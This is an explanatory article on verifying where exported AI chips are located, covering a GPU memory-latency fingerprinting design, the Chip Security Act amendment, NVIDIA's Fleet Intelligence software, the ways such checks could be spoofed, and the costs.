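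A small test cannot show that the method would work for a large fleet. After 100 correct comparisons in a row, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 comparisons without a mistake. With 100,000 chips to check, an error rate of 0.1 percent could still produce 100 false alarms each round.

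In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay published a related design that they call a topology certificate. It is for customers who rent a GPU and cannot obtain an attestation from its manufacturer. It fingerprints the chip using small differences in how long different parts of the chip take to read memory.

1. The customer runs an ordinary program on the rented GPU, without special access.
2. The GPU's processing units take turns reading from different places in memory, and the program times each read.
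3. The program reduces the times to a summary, which serves as a map of the delays across the chip.
4. It records hashes of the results and the software in a certificate, along with the network measurements.
5. A verifier checks the hashes and recomputes the conclusion from the summary, without needing a GPU.

Leaving aside the location evidence, which has its own hash, the certificate has the form

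certificate = H(program) ∥ H(settings) ∥ H(summary) ∥ H(raw data) ∥ device details and decision rule

The researchers rented five GPUs. The map of an RTX 5090 stayed almost unchanged over six hours at full load, with a correlation above 0.9997 between the first map and every later one. They then compared the delay patterns of individual processing units to tell this chip from an RTX PRO 6000, and the method assigned all 358 units to the correct chip.

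That 100 percent result is much weaker than it sounds, because the 358 processing units came from only two chips, and the chips were different models. One has 170 units and the other 188, so counting them would have been enough to tell the chips apart. A smuggler could substitute a chip of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their experiment does not show that the method can distinguish two such chips. They rely on earlier fingerprinting studies for that claim.

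The evidence is better for recognising a type of chip. The delays showed no internal division in a V100, two groups of 66 processing units in an H200 and two groups of 74 in a B200. The B200 is made of two joined pieces of silicon, and reading across the join took about 15 nanoseconds longer. A customer who pays for a B200 could use this pattern to detect that the provider has supplied a V100.

Six hours is also a short test for hardware that may run for years. Chips age, and their temperature and firmware change. If the fingerprint drifts, the verifier must either accept looser matches, which makes substitution easier, or record a new fingerprint, which requires being sure that the chip is still the original. The first fingerprint must also be taken before the chip can be diverted, most plausibly by the manufacturer.

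### Joining the fingerprint to the delay

A fingerprint helps establish a chip's location only if the same chip also sent the timed reply. Alpay and Alpay argue that their certificate prevents relays because a different machine could not reproduce the enrolled chip's map, but their published measurements do not quite support this. In the B200 test, the landmarks timed a reply from an open network port on the host, which did not depend on the GPU. A full scan of the B200's memory takes about 2.5 seconds, far too long to fit into a round trip of a few milliseconds.

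Hashing the map and the delays together shows that they belong to the same record, but not that they came from the same machine. The verifier could therefore accept one machine's fingerprint combined with another's location. The certificate formula also contains no nonce. Unlike a private key, a fingerprint is not secret once someone has recorded it, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the measurements are new and came from a real chip.

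The host must also cooperate, since it can refuse to run the program, cut the power or block the network measurements. Alpay and Alpay say their guarantee is a check for cooperative hosts and is not tamper-proof. They consider hardware attestation stronger where a GPU offers it. Fingerprints could add to the evidence from a signing key, but the published tests do not yet justify replacing the key with them.

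### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the main US proposal for checking where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required exported chips to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". Later versions give the government a choice of methods.

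In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. The amendment lists three methods and allows others that the Secretary finds reliable. In the description of one listed method, "attestation" has its ordinary sense of a company's formal statement, with no signature from the hardware.

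| Method | What it links to a place | What a regulator might wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | The chips that inspectors find on the day | Chips that are there only for the visit |
| Statements by a US-based or other approved company | The company's records | An inventory that is false or out of date |
| Timed challenges from a trusted landmark server | The signing key | A key that is no longer in its original chip |

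The Secretary could choose different methods for different regions and companies, and could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. This record would help with the third method, because a regulator could compare each answer with the chip's recorded location. Companies might also have to report chips whose location they cannot confirm.

The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a function that disables chips outside an approved area, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. A failed check would therefore lead to an investigation while the chip kept working. Software fingerprints would be compatible with the amendment, but the Act would not direct the Secretary to require a new enclosure to protect the key. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they put US companies at an undue disadvantage and certain other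 conditions were met.

The Act had not become law by 9 December 2026. It was in the House's final version of the defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had let it advance by approving it and two other export-control bills the week before.

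### NVIDIA's software and its position

NVIDIA has begun to check where its chips are before the law requires it. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States specialising in AI chip rental must use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes the company as saying that it wants to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

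The requirement affects companies that want to keep doing business with NVIDIA. A smuggler's customer has no reason to install the software, so the most useful sign of smuggling may be a chip that NVIDIA sold to a cloud company but that never appears in the system. A server's data about itself is also weaker evidence than a signed answer to a timed challenge, because the operator controls the server.

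In May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

NVIDIA has been less open about whether the Act's requirements are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*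 (2026). The Fleet Intelligence announcement, less than three weeks later, makes it harder to argue that using delay to check locations is infeasible, but it does not settle whether the checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

### Spoofing, security and cost

IAPS, which supports delay checks, accepts that moderately or highly capable adversaries could manipulate them, but expects that combining them with a central chip register would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state groups. This is plausible because, as with workload certificates, if the register counts each key only once, one extracted key can hide only one missing chip. A flaw that exposed many keys at once would remove this protection.

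Some critics think the Act is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that timed challenges are only one option and that inspections need only be "periodic". An operator who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, so Rehman wants random visits like those nuclear inspectors make. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the text of the June amendment supports both objections. However, the amendment would not prevent the Secretary from ordering random visits.

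Industry groups make the opposite complaint. Transformer reports that they asked Congress for a full technical review before it imposed "burdensome" requirements. NVIDIA worries that foreign customers will distrust chips that the US government can track, and Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of NVIDIA's products. Buyers might then turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Other critics compare location checks to the Clipper chip, a US proposal from the 1990s that would have given the government a way into encrypted communications.

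Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, argues in AI Frontiers that a delay check needs far less access than the Clipper chip did. The landmark server receives a signature and measures a time, which reveals nothing about the data or the program on the GPU and gives only a rough location. Customers would still have to trust the firmware that answers the challenge, and a promise that it does nothing else may not convince a government that already distrusts the manufacturer. The checks could also help exporters, because the United States might allow more sales to countries with a high risk of smuggling if it could confirm where the chips were. The June amendment calls for the Secretary to consider such changes.

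Estimates of the cost vary with the size of the network. IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that rate, $1 million would pay for only about ten servers over four years, so the first estimate fits a small network around the most likely smuggling routes better than worldwide coverage. Renting existing servers, as in the H100 demonstration, could reduce either figure. Both are small compared with the value of the chips, which is about $3 billion for 100,000 H100s at the price Baker and colleagues assume.

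The government's own costs would be modest too. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version a House committee approved in March would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. This excludes what companies would spend to build the mechanisms, because the office does not count conditions for an export licence as a new mandate. The money would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls. They would have to write the rules, process licences and identify unlicensed exporters, which would leave them little time to follow up on chips that fail a location check.

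Even if a chip is in its declared location, someone in a restricted country may be using it over the internet. NVIDIA said in November that it would also apply new US rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide. To enforce those rules, a regulator needs to know who is using the chip, which it can't learn from a round-trip time.
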